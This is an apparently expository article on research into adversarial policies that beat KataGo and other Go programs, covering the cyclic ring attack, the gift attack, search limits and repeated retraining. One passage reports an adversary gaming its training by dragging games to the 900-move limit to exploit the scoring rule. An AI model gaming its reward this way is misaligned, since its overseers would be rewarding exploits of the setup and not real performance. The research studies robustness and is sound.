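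The first adversary trained against six KataGo networks, all playing without search. It then won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against the newest of them, which again played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 days of V100 GPU time, 0.13% of the GPU time used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo then passes before capturing the scattered stones. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of the area it appears to control.

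In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last stone, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it then passed and lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted the results of these games almost perfectly, so networks of this kind can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play training included too few of them.

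The loss is genuine, even though a human might also pass in such a position and expect the stray stones to come off. Wang and colleagues switched off KataGo's optional settings for playing under human conventions. The network also receives the scoring rules as input, and it had trained under the rules used in these games at least as often as under any others. Part of the weakness may still come from confusing one set of rules with another, because KataGo's training varied the rules, and Wu estimated that this set made up only a few percent of the data, perhaps rising to 20%.

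A little search was enough to stop the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. With the more faithful model of KataGo's search, the adversary won 88% of games at 8 visits but 8% at 16. The attack failed at 32 or more visits.

Wang and colleagues also blocked the attack with a hard-coded rule that forbids KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

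The patch created a new weakness, however. Go has a standoff called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player wants to move. The right response is often to pass, which the patched program usually cannot do. Another adversary, trained from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program. It lost to the original program, which could pass.

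### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues next trained a new adversary against the patched version. Its curriculum had 28 stages. The first victim was an early KataGo network without search, and the last was the newest network with 131,072 visits. The resulting adversary also beat the original KataGo, so its success did not depend on the patch. It used 600 visits a move in all these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Wins against the original KataGo | Wins against the patched KataGo |
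|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 games | Not tested |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 games | Not tested |

Based on fifty games, the attack's true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%. That much search takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps KataGo, but it did not stop the attack at any level practical for an ordinary game.

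Training this adversary took about 2,223 days of V100 time, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of this compute went to the later stages, where KataGo had to search at length in every training game. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary found the attack gradually. A Go expert on the team reviewed games from different points in its training and saw no consistent strategy in the early ones. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was luring KataGo into building one huge group with few liberties, which KataGo failed to defend in time. This worked against the newest network without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly targeted cyclic groups, which are connected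 groups that close into a ring around other stones. It started to win consistently against KataGo with substantial search only near 500 million steps, by setting traps that KataGo could no longer escape several moves before the capture.

As the adversary got better at beating strong networks, it got worse against the weak one it had first trained on. The expert's explanation was that the weak network, like a human beginner, makes many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happen to save the group.

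### One game, move by move

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with its own stones, and the adversary then surrounds those. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits a move.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it kept close to the edges, which let KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's strength in the centre made it more likely to ignore later moves there.

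At move 74, the adversary started using the supposedly dead stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it led KataGo into forming a group in the upper left that looped around and connected to itself, while slowly surrounding that group from outside. Until the adversary played move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with one straightforward move, which someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 the group could no longer escape. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover from so large a loss.

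The attack tends to produce lopsided results because the adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap. *Cyclic attack*, the website's page of game records, includes eight games against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points, on a board with 361 points.

The adversary lost some games because its model of KataGo used little compute. It lost nine of the 50 games at one million visits. In five of those nine, it reached a winning position but then made a mistake that let KataGo's group escape. When Wang and colleagues replayed the five positions with a search that modeled KataGo more faithfully, the adversary found the right move in all of them. In three, modeling KataGo with 100 visits or fewer was enough. This kind of attack could therefore achieve higher win rates than the adversary did.

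### Why the adversary loses to amateurs

One author, a novice at Go, beat both adversaries, winning overwhelmingly against the passing adversary and by 36.5 and 65.5 points against the cyclic adversary. Wang and colleagues also let anyone play the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The adversary's losses to ordinary players are the last piece of evidence that Wang and colleagues require for a real exploit. A program that was better at Go than KataGo would easily beat a novice, so the adversary's wins must depend on something particular to KataGo's play.

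The test was slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played humans. A correct model of its human opponents might have helped, but Wang and colleagues doubt it would have made much difference, since the adversaries often did badly even against other versions of KataGo.

Other results also suggest that the cyclic adversary relies on a specific trick. It only won on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it built rings. Searching further ahead makes KataGo stronger at ordinary Go, but against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own and didn't improve with more.

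### Other Go programs and attacks by hand

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary against two other Go programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched enough to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits, so even the best humans would almost never beat them. The adversary still predicted the moves KataGo would make, and its opponents often played different ones. Its low win rates may therefore be due to poor predictions as much as to any greater resistance to the attack.

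Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used their strategy without help from a computer. He could adjust to the program he was facing, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available there at the time.

Pelrine first sets up an inner group and gets the program to surround it. He then surrounds the resulting ring and makes sure he can capture it before the program starts to defend. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

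He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed before the game begins. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional given nine stones would be practically certain to beat anyone, human or machine. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement still had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured important stones. It did neither and had resigned by move 227.

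Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat the strong programs Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before they published it. Finding the attack took over a million training games, but a skilled human could then learn it from the game records.

### Shin Jin-seo's match and Ke Jie's remarks

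Beating KataGo by playing well is much harder. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games against it in Seoul in July 2026. The Korea Times reports that he started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth an estimated 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. Even so, many experts had said beforehand that a single win would be a success.

KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards with 20 seconds a move, while Shin had five hours, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. The program also could not compute during Shin's turns. It could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

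Shin had spent months studying KataGo, and he planned to avoid fights and protect his territory. In the first game, it was the program that put its human opponent in an unfamiliar position. KataGo's second move was one he had never seen, and he said afterwards that it wrecked his preparation. NOWnews' *AI讓兩子照擊潰韓國棋王！* reports that his lead shrank until he tried to capture a large group in the centre. The group escaped, and he resigned after 245 moves.

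He won the second game by 4.5 points after 290 moves. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed a complicated standard opening for more than 50 moves without an error, then cut KataGo's central group in two at move 102 and came out ahead in the fight. He won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

Shin said KataGo's weakness was that it does not take desperate risks when behind. This may have helped his cautious plan, but his lead came from the handicap, and he had to play extremely well to keep it. He told reporters he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two handicap stones.

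Pelrine had won while giving his opponent a nine-stone handicap, whereas the world's best player received a two-stone handicap and still lost a game. The comparison is rough because the matches were at least three years apart and the programs differed. KataGo's developers had also begun training it on cyclic positions in December 2022. But the gap is far too large for general skill at Go to explain Pelrine's wins.

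A month after Shin's match, Ke Jie discussed this other way of winning in a livestream. Ke is a Chinese professional with eight world titles who lost all three of his games against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post on a Chinese news site, reports him saying that a human can now beat the strongest programs by playing dumb. He said people first used a very weak AI to beat strong ones, then found that humans could do it too, even after giving the program nine stones. As he described it, the human makes messy moves and the program follows along, slowly wearing itself out. Ke called this exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength.

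His account closely matches the work of Wang and colleagues and Pelrine's games, so it probably describes the known attack and isn't evidence of a new one. It also makes the attack sound easier than it is. Wang and colleagues tested simple opponents that played random moves, filled in the edges, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's last move. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to the random player, but none of these opponents did well once KataGo searched with at least four visits, and they almost never beat the patched version. Moves that beat KataGo with search have to build a ring and close off its escape, even if they look aimless.

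Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug in 2017. Nobody can check this, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. The closest evidence comes from Timbers and colleagues, who trained an adversary in a similar way against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The adversary won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

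## What KataGo misjudges and why more search does not reliably correct it

For most of a game it loses to the cyclic adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Wang and colleagues found that this estimate collapses late, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. In lost games at 4,096 visits a move, KataGo's predictions were much worse than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games they swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

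KataGo leaves the ring undefended because it evaluates the group as safe, and a player with a safe group and a huge lead has no reason to defend it.

### How a ring could inflate the count of liberties

Wu, who wrote KataGo, has proposed an explanation for the mistake, but it is still a hypothesis. The evidence comes from the network's outputs and broad patterns in its activations, and nobody has shown the faulty calculation itself.

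KataGo uses a convolutional network, which holds a set of numbers for every point on the board and updates them layer by layer. Each layer mostly combines the numbers at a point with those of the eight points around it, so information about the far end of a group has to travel one point at a time, over many layers. KataGo also has layers that summarize the whole board, but these summaries do not show which liberties belong to which group.

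Wu suggests that the network passes running totals of liberties along connected stones. For example, if a stone in a horizontal chain receives a total of three liberties from the stone to its east, and the point just north of it is empty, the network would add one and pass a total of four to the stone to its west. It would pass other totals from west to east in the same way. In a chain with two ends, or a group that branches like a tree, every total eventually reaches an end and stops.

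Because a ring has no end, a running total of its liberties comes back to stones that have already contributed, and they add their liberties again. If a ring has six liberties, a total that goes round three times reaches 18, and the group seems to need three times as many enemy moves to capture as it really does. To avoid this, the network would have to track where each part of the total came from, which is more complicated and harder to learn. Very small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, should cause no trouble because they fit within the reach of a few layers and occur all the time in training.

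The same mistake could affect eyes, which are empty spaces that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu describes a network that counts eyes or liberties by following a group's stones in every direction until there are no more. If it counted one eye twice, it would evaluate a doomed group as impossible to capture, however many enemy stones surrounded it.

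Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so the simple method is almost always right. Even when it miscounts, the group often survives. Training therefore provides little signal for correcting the mistake. Some games with large rings may provide none, because neither copy of KataGo is likely to attack a group that both evaluate as safe.

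Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right, even if some details were wrong. He had tested many positions in which the adversary had caused a misjudgement. When he edited them to break the ring but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner stones.

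One reader doubted that miscounting fully explained the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that those problems contain no large ring, so KataGo's success on them is further evidence that the ring matters. He also checked the outputs of three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all of them badly misjudged groups that form such a ring. Their developers had trained them independently, so the cause is unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training.

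The simplest version of the hypothesis has a problem, because KataGo's network does not have to work out how many liberties a group has now. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu's paper on KataGo, lists liberties among the features that the program calculates with ordinary code and gives to the network. But a group's survival also depends on its eyes and on the moves still to come. The network has to estimate survival for itself, and it could still count something twice. Leela Zero's network receives no liberty counts and makes the same mistake, so the extra input seems to matter little here.

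*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that cyclic attacks also beat a Go program built on a vision transformer, a type of network that can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. This is evidence against the part of the hypothesis about convolution. The rarity of rings in self-play could still explain why both kinds of network fail.

Go programs of this kind misjudged other things before rings. Many of them have trouble with ladders, a beginner's tactic in which one side chases a group diagonally across the board, because the outcome depends on stones far away. They also occasionally overlook that a very large group is about to run out of liberties, and they mishandle some complicated openings. Wang and colleagues describe how KataGo's developers dealt with each problem by hand, adding code that reads ladders, supplying the liberty counts and putting a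 large collection of opening variations into the training.

Such repairs require someone to know about the weakness and think it worth fixing. Wu had seen ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero misjudge rings a couple of years before the attack. But rings were so rare in normal play that the mistake seemed unimportant, and nobody knew that an opponent could produce them game after game.

### Positions that differ by one stone

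Wang and colleagues looked for a representation of the ring inside the network. They paired positions containing a ring with copies changed just enough to break it, for example by switching the colour of one stone. The changes left the best move, the leader and the safety of every group the same, and altered the score by at most one point. One pair came from a board they built by hand, another from a game in which one of the researchers attacked KataGo, and a third from a game the adversary played.

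The two boards in each pair are practically the same to a human player. In the first two pairs, where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations on the two boards, without any search. Layer 26 has 256 channels, each a map of the board with one number per point. Two or three of these channels differed across the whole board, although only a stone or two had changed. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference.

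As a check, Wang and colleagues made an equally small change to a position in which the ring was already broken, and the same channels showed nothing unusual. In the third pair, where the ring was safe either way, the channels differed, but more faintly.

The researchers also gave one position with a ring to two versions of KataGo, from before and after its developers added cyclic positions to the training, and the same channels stood out. Training on rings changed these channels in much the same way as removing the ring did, which links them more firmly to the misjudgement.

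The error may start earlier in the network, though. Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of KataGo and found that the most recent retrained one gradually began to differ after about layer 11 and differed strongly by around layer 21. They therefore think the error may begin before layer 26 and only show most clearly in that layer's channels.

These experiments are good evidence that the network responds to the ring itself. They are weaker evidence for Wu's explanation, because nobody has shown that the channels contain a count of liberties or eyes. The difference appears late in the network, which fits his account, since a total needs many layers to travel round a large ring. But any other calculation that depended on the whole ring would probably appear late too.

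### How the search chooses what to examine

KataGo can misjudge a position without losing the game, because it searches before it moves. It chooses moves in its search tree using PUCT, the same kind of rule AlphaZero uses. A move's score is its average value so far, Q, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, plus an exploration bonus of c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)). The bonus is large for moves with a high policy probability P and few visits N(s,a), and grows slowly with the visits N(s) to the position. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the move that is worst for KataGo, still using KataGo's own policy probabilities.

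A move that the search has never tried has no average value yet, so KataGo assumes one by subtracting β · √T from the average value of the position, where β is a constant and T is the total probability the network gives to the moves already tried. Once the search has tried the moves that the network considers likely, T is close to 1, and every remaining move starts with a value about β below the position's average.

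### Why many visits can repeat one mistake

Averaging removes errors only if they differ from one position to the next. Write the network's value for position i as v + b + e_i, where v is the true value, b is an error common to all the positions and e_i is an independent error that averages zero. The mean of n such values is

v + b + (e_1 + … + e_n) / n.

If the independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, their contribution to the mean has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √n, or about 0.01 for 1,000 positions. Averaging over more positions does not reduce the common error b.

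When there is a ring on the board, the positions KataGo searches probably share much of the network's error. The search examines thousands of continuations, but a few moves elsewhere leave the ring intact, so nearly all the resulting positions contain it. Suppose that KataGo's group is doomed and the true value is −1, but the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning whenever the ring is present. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, 99% corresponds to 0.98. The average of these values is about 0.98 whether the search evaluates 1,000 positions or a million.

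The policy network causes a separate problem if it gives the saving move a very low probability. If that probability is 0.0001 and c is 1, the move's exploration bonus is 0.0001 · √N(s) until the search tries it. The bonus is 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position and about 0.32 after 10 million, so a thousand times as much search makes it only about 32 times larger.

The move also has to overcome its initial disadvantage. If β is 0.2 and the other moves all look about equally good, the search will not try the saving move until 0.0001 · √N(s) exceeds 0.2, which takes 4 million visits to the position where the move is available. If that position is several moves ahead in the tree, it receives only a fraction of the search's total visits.

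Trying the saving move once is still not enough, because the network predicts a KataGo win after both the saving move and the losing ones. The search has no basis for preferring the saving move until it finds that the others lose. Finding this requires following the opponent's attack, and the search relies on KataGo's own network to suggest the attacking moves. A network that evaluates the ring as safe will probably give those moves low probabilities too.

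### When the search reaches the capture

The common error disappears once a line of play reaches the capture, because the captured stones come off the board and the ring no longer exists. The network then correctly evaluates KataGo as far behind.

The first capturing line that the search finds hardly affects the average. If 999 positions have a value of 0.98 and one has a value of −0.98, the mean is still 0.978. But the search favors opponent moves that hurt KataGo, so it visits the capturing line more and more often, and the average falls. Once the losing move looks worse than its alternatives, the search starts to visit the saving move. With unlimited search, KataGo would play perfectly regardless of its network's evaluations.

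Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to find a winning move. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and picked the last position in each that was still winnable for KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether it ranked a winning move first. They did the same with six positions in which the capture was only three moves away. The counts of correct choices were as follows.

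| Visits | Ten last chances to win | Six last chances, three moves before the capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Half a million visits is a lot for one move but quite feasible. The one position left unsolved in the last column needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits. One of the two unsolved positions in the middle column was less clear, because KataGo chose a move that put off the decision without winning or losing.

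These positions came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself. The average was 8.4 in 25 of the final version's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, and 6.4 in 25 of the older version's wins against KataGo with far less search. Every trap in the first group took at least five moves, while six in the second took only three.

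Two moves is a large difference because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each extra move. This difference also helps explain why the adversary needed so much training against KataGo with search. An opponent that can learn how far ahead a program usually searches can place the capture just beyond that point.

Adding more search eventually becomes impractical. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move and gave it a billion visits for each, roughly a hundred times as many as programs use in typical tournaments against each other. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

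Search can also fail over long sequences that contain no trap. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can win with a simple strategy. Whenever White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black joins those two, and otherwise Black joins any two groups. Eventually all of Black's groups connect and surround a large white group. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers suspect this is because Black has to answer correctly every time over a long stretch, and one slip loses the game. An opponent might never be able to bring this position about, so it is better evidence of the limits of KataGo's play than of its exploitability.

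### How much search protects KataGo

The adversary's win rate drops from about 97% when KataGo searches 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues point out that the drop has possible explanations besides the obvious one, which is that KataGo's judgement improves.

The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network alone, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. An older version of the adversary, given an exact model of KataGo's search, won all its games at visit counts where the policy-only model had started to fail. Some of the drop in the adversary's win rate therefore comes from its own prediction mistakes. KataGo may also form fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

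A win for KataGo does not prove that it noticed the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost, and in every one the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring but played something else and let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with ordinary moves that a player far ahead would make anyway.

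The tests on fixed positions avoid these problems, because the board is the same at every level of search and no adversary has to predict anything. They are the best evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, but they cover only 16 positions, because each took an expert a lot of work to analyse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that search is useful protection but that KataGo could not rely on it alone. KataGo is less vulnerable to the older attack with half a million visits than with 1,600. But even ten million visits were not enough against the stronger adversary, and users cannot know in advance how many moves ahead KataGo will need to look to avoid the next trap. The researchers doubt that more search could fix the vulnerability without a revolution in hardware.

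### A separate attack on AlphaZero

KataGo is one program with one well-known weakness, so its results might not apply to other programs that combine a network with search. Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a copy of AlphaZero. Their attack won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

Their adversary trained for 100,000 learning steps, while the AlphaZero copy had trained for 800,000. To check that the method worked, the researchers first tried it on players whose exact weaknesses they could calculate. Against a player who acted at random in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, it won about 90% of what the best possible response would win.

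The win rates give a rough measure of exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary played both colours equally often, it averaged 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 points a game against AlphaZero without search and 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 against AlphaZero with 800 visits of search. Perfect play would average 0 under the same conditions, so these averages are lower bounds on AlphaZero's exploitability. The gap between them might be smaller with a better adversary.

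This victim's strength is uncertain because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it, at 800 visits, with several older programs, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's 300 best players to slightly above the best human. The attack is therefore weaker evidence that superhuman programs are vulnerable than the attack on KataGo at ten million visits.

The developers trained the other victim with the original AlphaZero code, so KataGo's special inputs and other additions cannot explain its failure. Search made both programs harder to beat, but the adversary still won most of its games against each at the highest level of search the researchers tried.

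### KataGo against perfect endgame play

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested the program on Go endgame puzzles that no adversary had chosen to fool it. In these puzzles, most of the board is settled and only a few small areas remain open. Another program, an exact solver, can find every winning move in such positions by analysing each area separately and then working out which one to play in first.

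Husna and Müller started with 22 puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a tiny mistake changes the result. They also used modified versions that separate the areas more clearly, and made easier positions by playing some of the puzzles out perfectly or simplifying one of them. They counted how often a strong KataGo network chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

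| Positions | Number | Network without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Later positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

A little search helped in every case. Husna and Müller then raised the number of visits from 100 to 102,400 by repeated doubling. A much weaker network kept improving, although its success rate reached only about 60% on the original and modified puzzles. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. The two harder sets have only 22 puzzles each, so one puzzle changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and small changes mean little. Even so, a thousand times as much search did not bring the strong network close to perfect play.

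KataGo also played against the exact solver from positions in the perfect games, with 500 visits a move, and kept its win in 90.8% of the matches. This win rate is lower than its success rate on single moves because it has to choose correctly several times in a row. For example, if it had a 98% chance of getting each move right, it would get five in a row right only about 90% of the time.

These mistakes are much smaller than the loss of a ring. They lose about half a point in positions where moves differ very little in value, and they would rarely matter in an ordinary game. An opponent who wanted to exploit them would first have to reach an endgame that close. As with the ring, the network's evaluations were wrong throughout the part of the tree that the search examined.

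In one puzzle, KataGo still did not choose the only winning move after more than 200,000 visits. The search first favoured a losing move that the policy network had rated highly. It later switched to another losing move that the policy network had rated low, and after 25,600 visits it concentrated almost entirely on that move. A low policy probability therefore does not always keep a move from getting visits, but here the values that the search averaged still led it to a wrong move.

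In another puzzle, search made the choice worse. Four moves won, and KataGo chose one of them after about 1,600 visits. With more visits, that move's estimated value fell and KataGo switched to a losing move. It had given high values to both winning and losing moves, so small changes in the averages determined its choice. Husna and Müller mention an earlier comparison of Leela Chess Zero with perfect endgame play that found similar reversals. In these cases, the network alone picked the right move, but a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

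## How KataGo was retrained and beaten again

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by writing out positions based on the adversary's games and starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. As players online found other rings that KataGo misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's training now included games in which a ring it had evaluated as safe was captured.

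The change took several hundred million training steps to stop the original adversary from winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a patched network from May 2023. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, about half its win rate against the unpatched program.

Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first attack, tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: KataGo's own patch, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against it. They had reasons to be optimistic. Go programs are far better than humans, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing robustly should not conflict with playing well, because the game is zero-sum. The weakness was also simple enough to explain to a novice in a few minutes.

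### Training on positions from the attack

The first target was KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much training on cyclic positions as the one from May. Over several months, Tseng and colleagues continued training Wang and colleagues' latest adversary, regularly replacing its victim with KataGo's newest network. The resulting adversary beat the December network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patch left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to settle on a narrow one.

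In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers went back to the same starting adversary and trained it against the May network. This took only 293 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor), and they stopped while its win rate was still rising. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, mainly by leading KataGo into larger, more elongated rings.

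The larger rings also worked against the older network from December 2023. At 65,536 visits, the attack using them won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained for months against that network and its predecessors. The older network therefore already had this weakness, but the earlier adversary had not found it.

Pelrine learned both attacks from the game records. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, he failed more than 20 times before winning with the narrow attack at 512 visits. In that game, his last threat against the ring also threatened to capture some other stones, which made the move worth playing anyway. He thinks this drew KataGo's search away from the danger to the ring. The attack with larger rings was easier to imitate, and he won with it on his third attempt, against the December network at 4,096 visits.

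### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a way to beat the December 2023 network without a ring. They trained another adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned to build rings, to make a different strategy more likely. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, the new adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

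The attack depends on positional superko, a rule forbidding any move that would recreate an earlier arrangement of stones on the whole board. Without such a rule, players could sometimes capture and recapture the same stones forever.

Suppose the adversary is Black and has a group that needs one more eye to live, but a single white stone sits where the eye would go. White has no reason to play in this area, but KataGo, playing White, adds a second stone next to the first. Black captures both. If White then captured the black stone that took them, the board would look exactly as it did before White added the second stone, so the rule forbids the move. White has to play somewhere else first, and unless that move makes a threat that Black must answer, Black completes the eye and the whole group lives.

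Another common version of the rule forbids repeating a board position only if the same player is to move. White's recapture would then be legal, because it was White's turn before the gift and would be Black's turn after the recapture, but the gift would still gain nothing.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary formed one eye at the top of the board, so from then on, giving up two stones there would revive the adversary's group. KataGo did this at move 344 and still appeared to be ahead. It did the same on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

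Wu attributes the mistake to overgeneralization. The shape occurs fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves usually makes it harmless, and the exact version of the superko rule almost never affects the value of a position. He found that the network's outputs in positions from the attack did not vary with the version of the rule. KataGo receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. However, White's recapture becomes illegal only after Black has taken the gift, so this input probably does not help KataGo detect the danger when it is choosing whether to offer the gift.

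Search corrects this mistake more easily than a misjudged ring, because the loss comes only two or three moves later. The adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond 1,024 visits. Pelrine managed the attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512. He suspects that KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it, but not search the area deeply enough to find what follows. That balance depends on the value of moves all over the board, and a human can't control it precisely.

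Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudge positions from the gift attack. Yet the gift adversary won no games against the network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked, even when that network used four visits. A network can misjudge these positions without losing to this adversary, because the adversary still has to steer the game into one.

Earlier in its training, the adversary learned an easier trick. The training program ended any game that reached 900 moves and scored the board as it stood, so the adversary dragged games out to the limit with long exchanges of captures and threats. Tseng and colleagues started counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. The share reached zero only after they made the penalty larger than the one for the worst possible ordinary loss.

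In February 2024, KataGo's developer also added positions from the gift attack to the training. Three months later, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence tried to find attacks in advance, whereas KataGo's patch had always followed somebody else's discovery of one. Tseng and colleagues started with the unpatched KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained them alternately. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its general strength. The researchers then froze KataGo and continued training the adversary against it. Unlike AlphaStar's league, which trained many agents at once, this scheme had a single line of adversaries, each trained further from the one before.

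Each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained on, but rarely all of them, even though the adversary's style of play was weak. With at least 16 visits, the victims also usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, probably because games from those rounds stayed in their training data. The ninth victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits but still clearly superhuman.

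That victim had not trained against the ninth adversary, which the researchers trained as a test. The adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, though the adversary had trained against no more than 512 visits.

All the adversaries in the series attacked rings, but the details varied. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The seventh and eighth made inner groups with kos, which are places where the two sides can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth eventually settled on a small diamond of four stones. A human defends against every version the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties.

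An outside attacker would not have access to the eight earlier victims. To test such an attack, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the ninth victim, starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It rediscovered the ring and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

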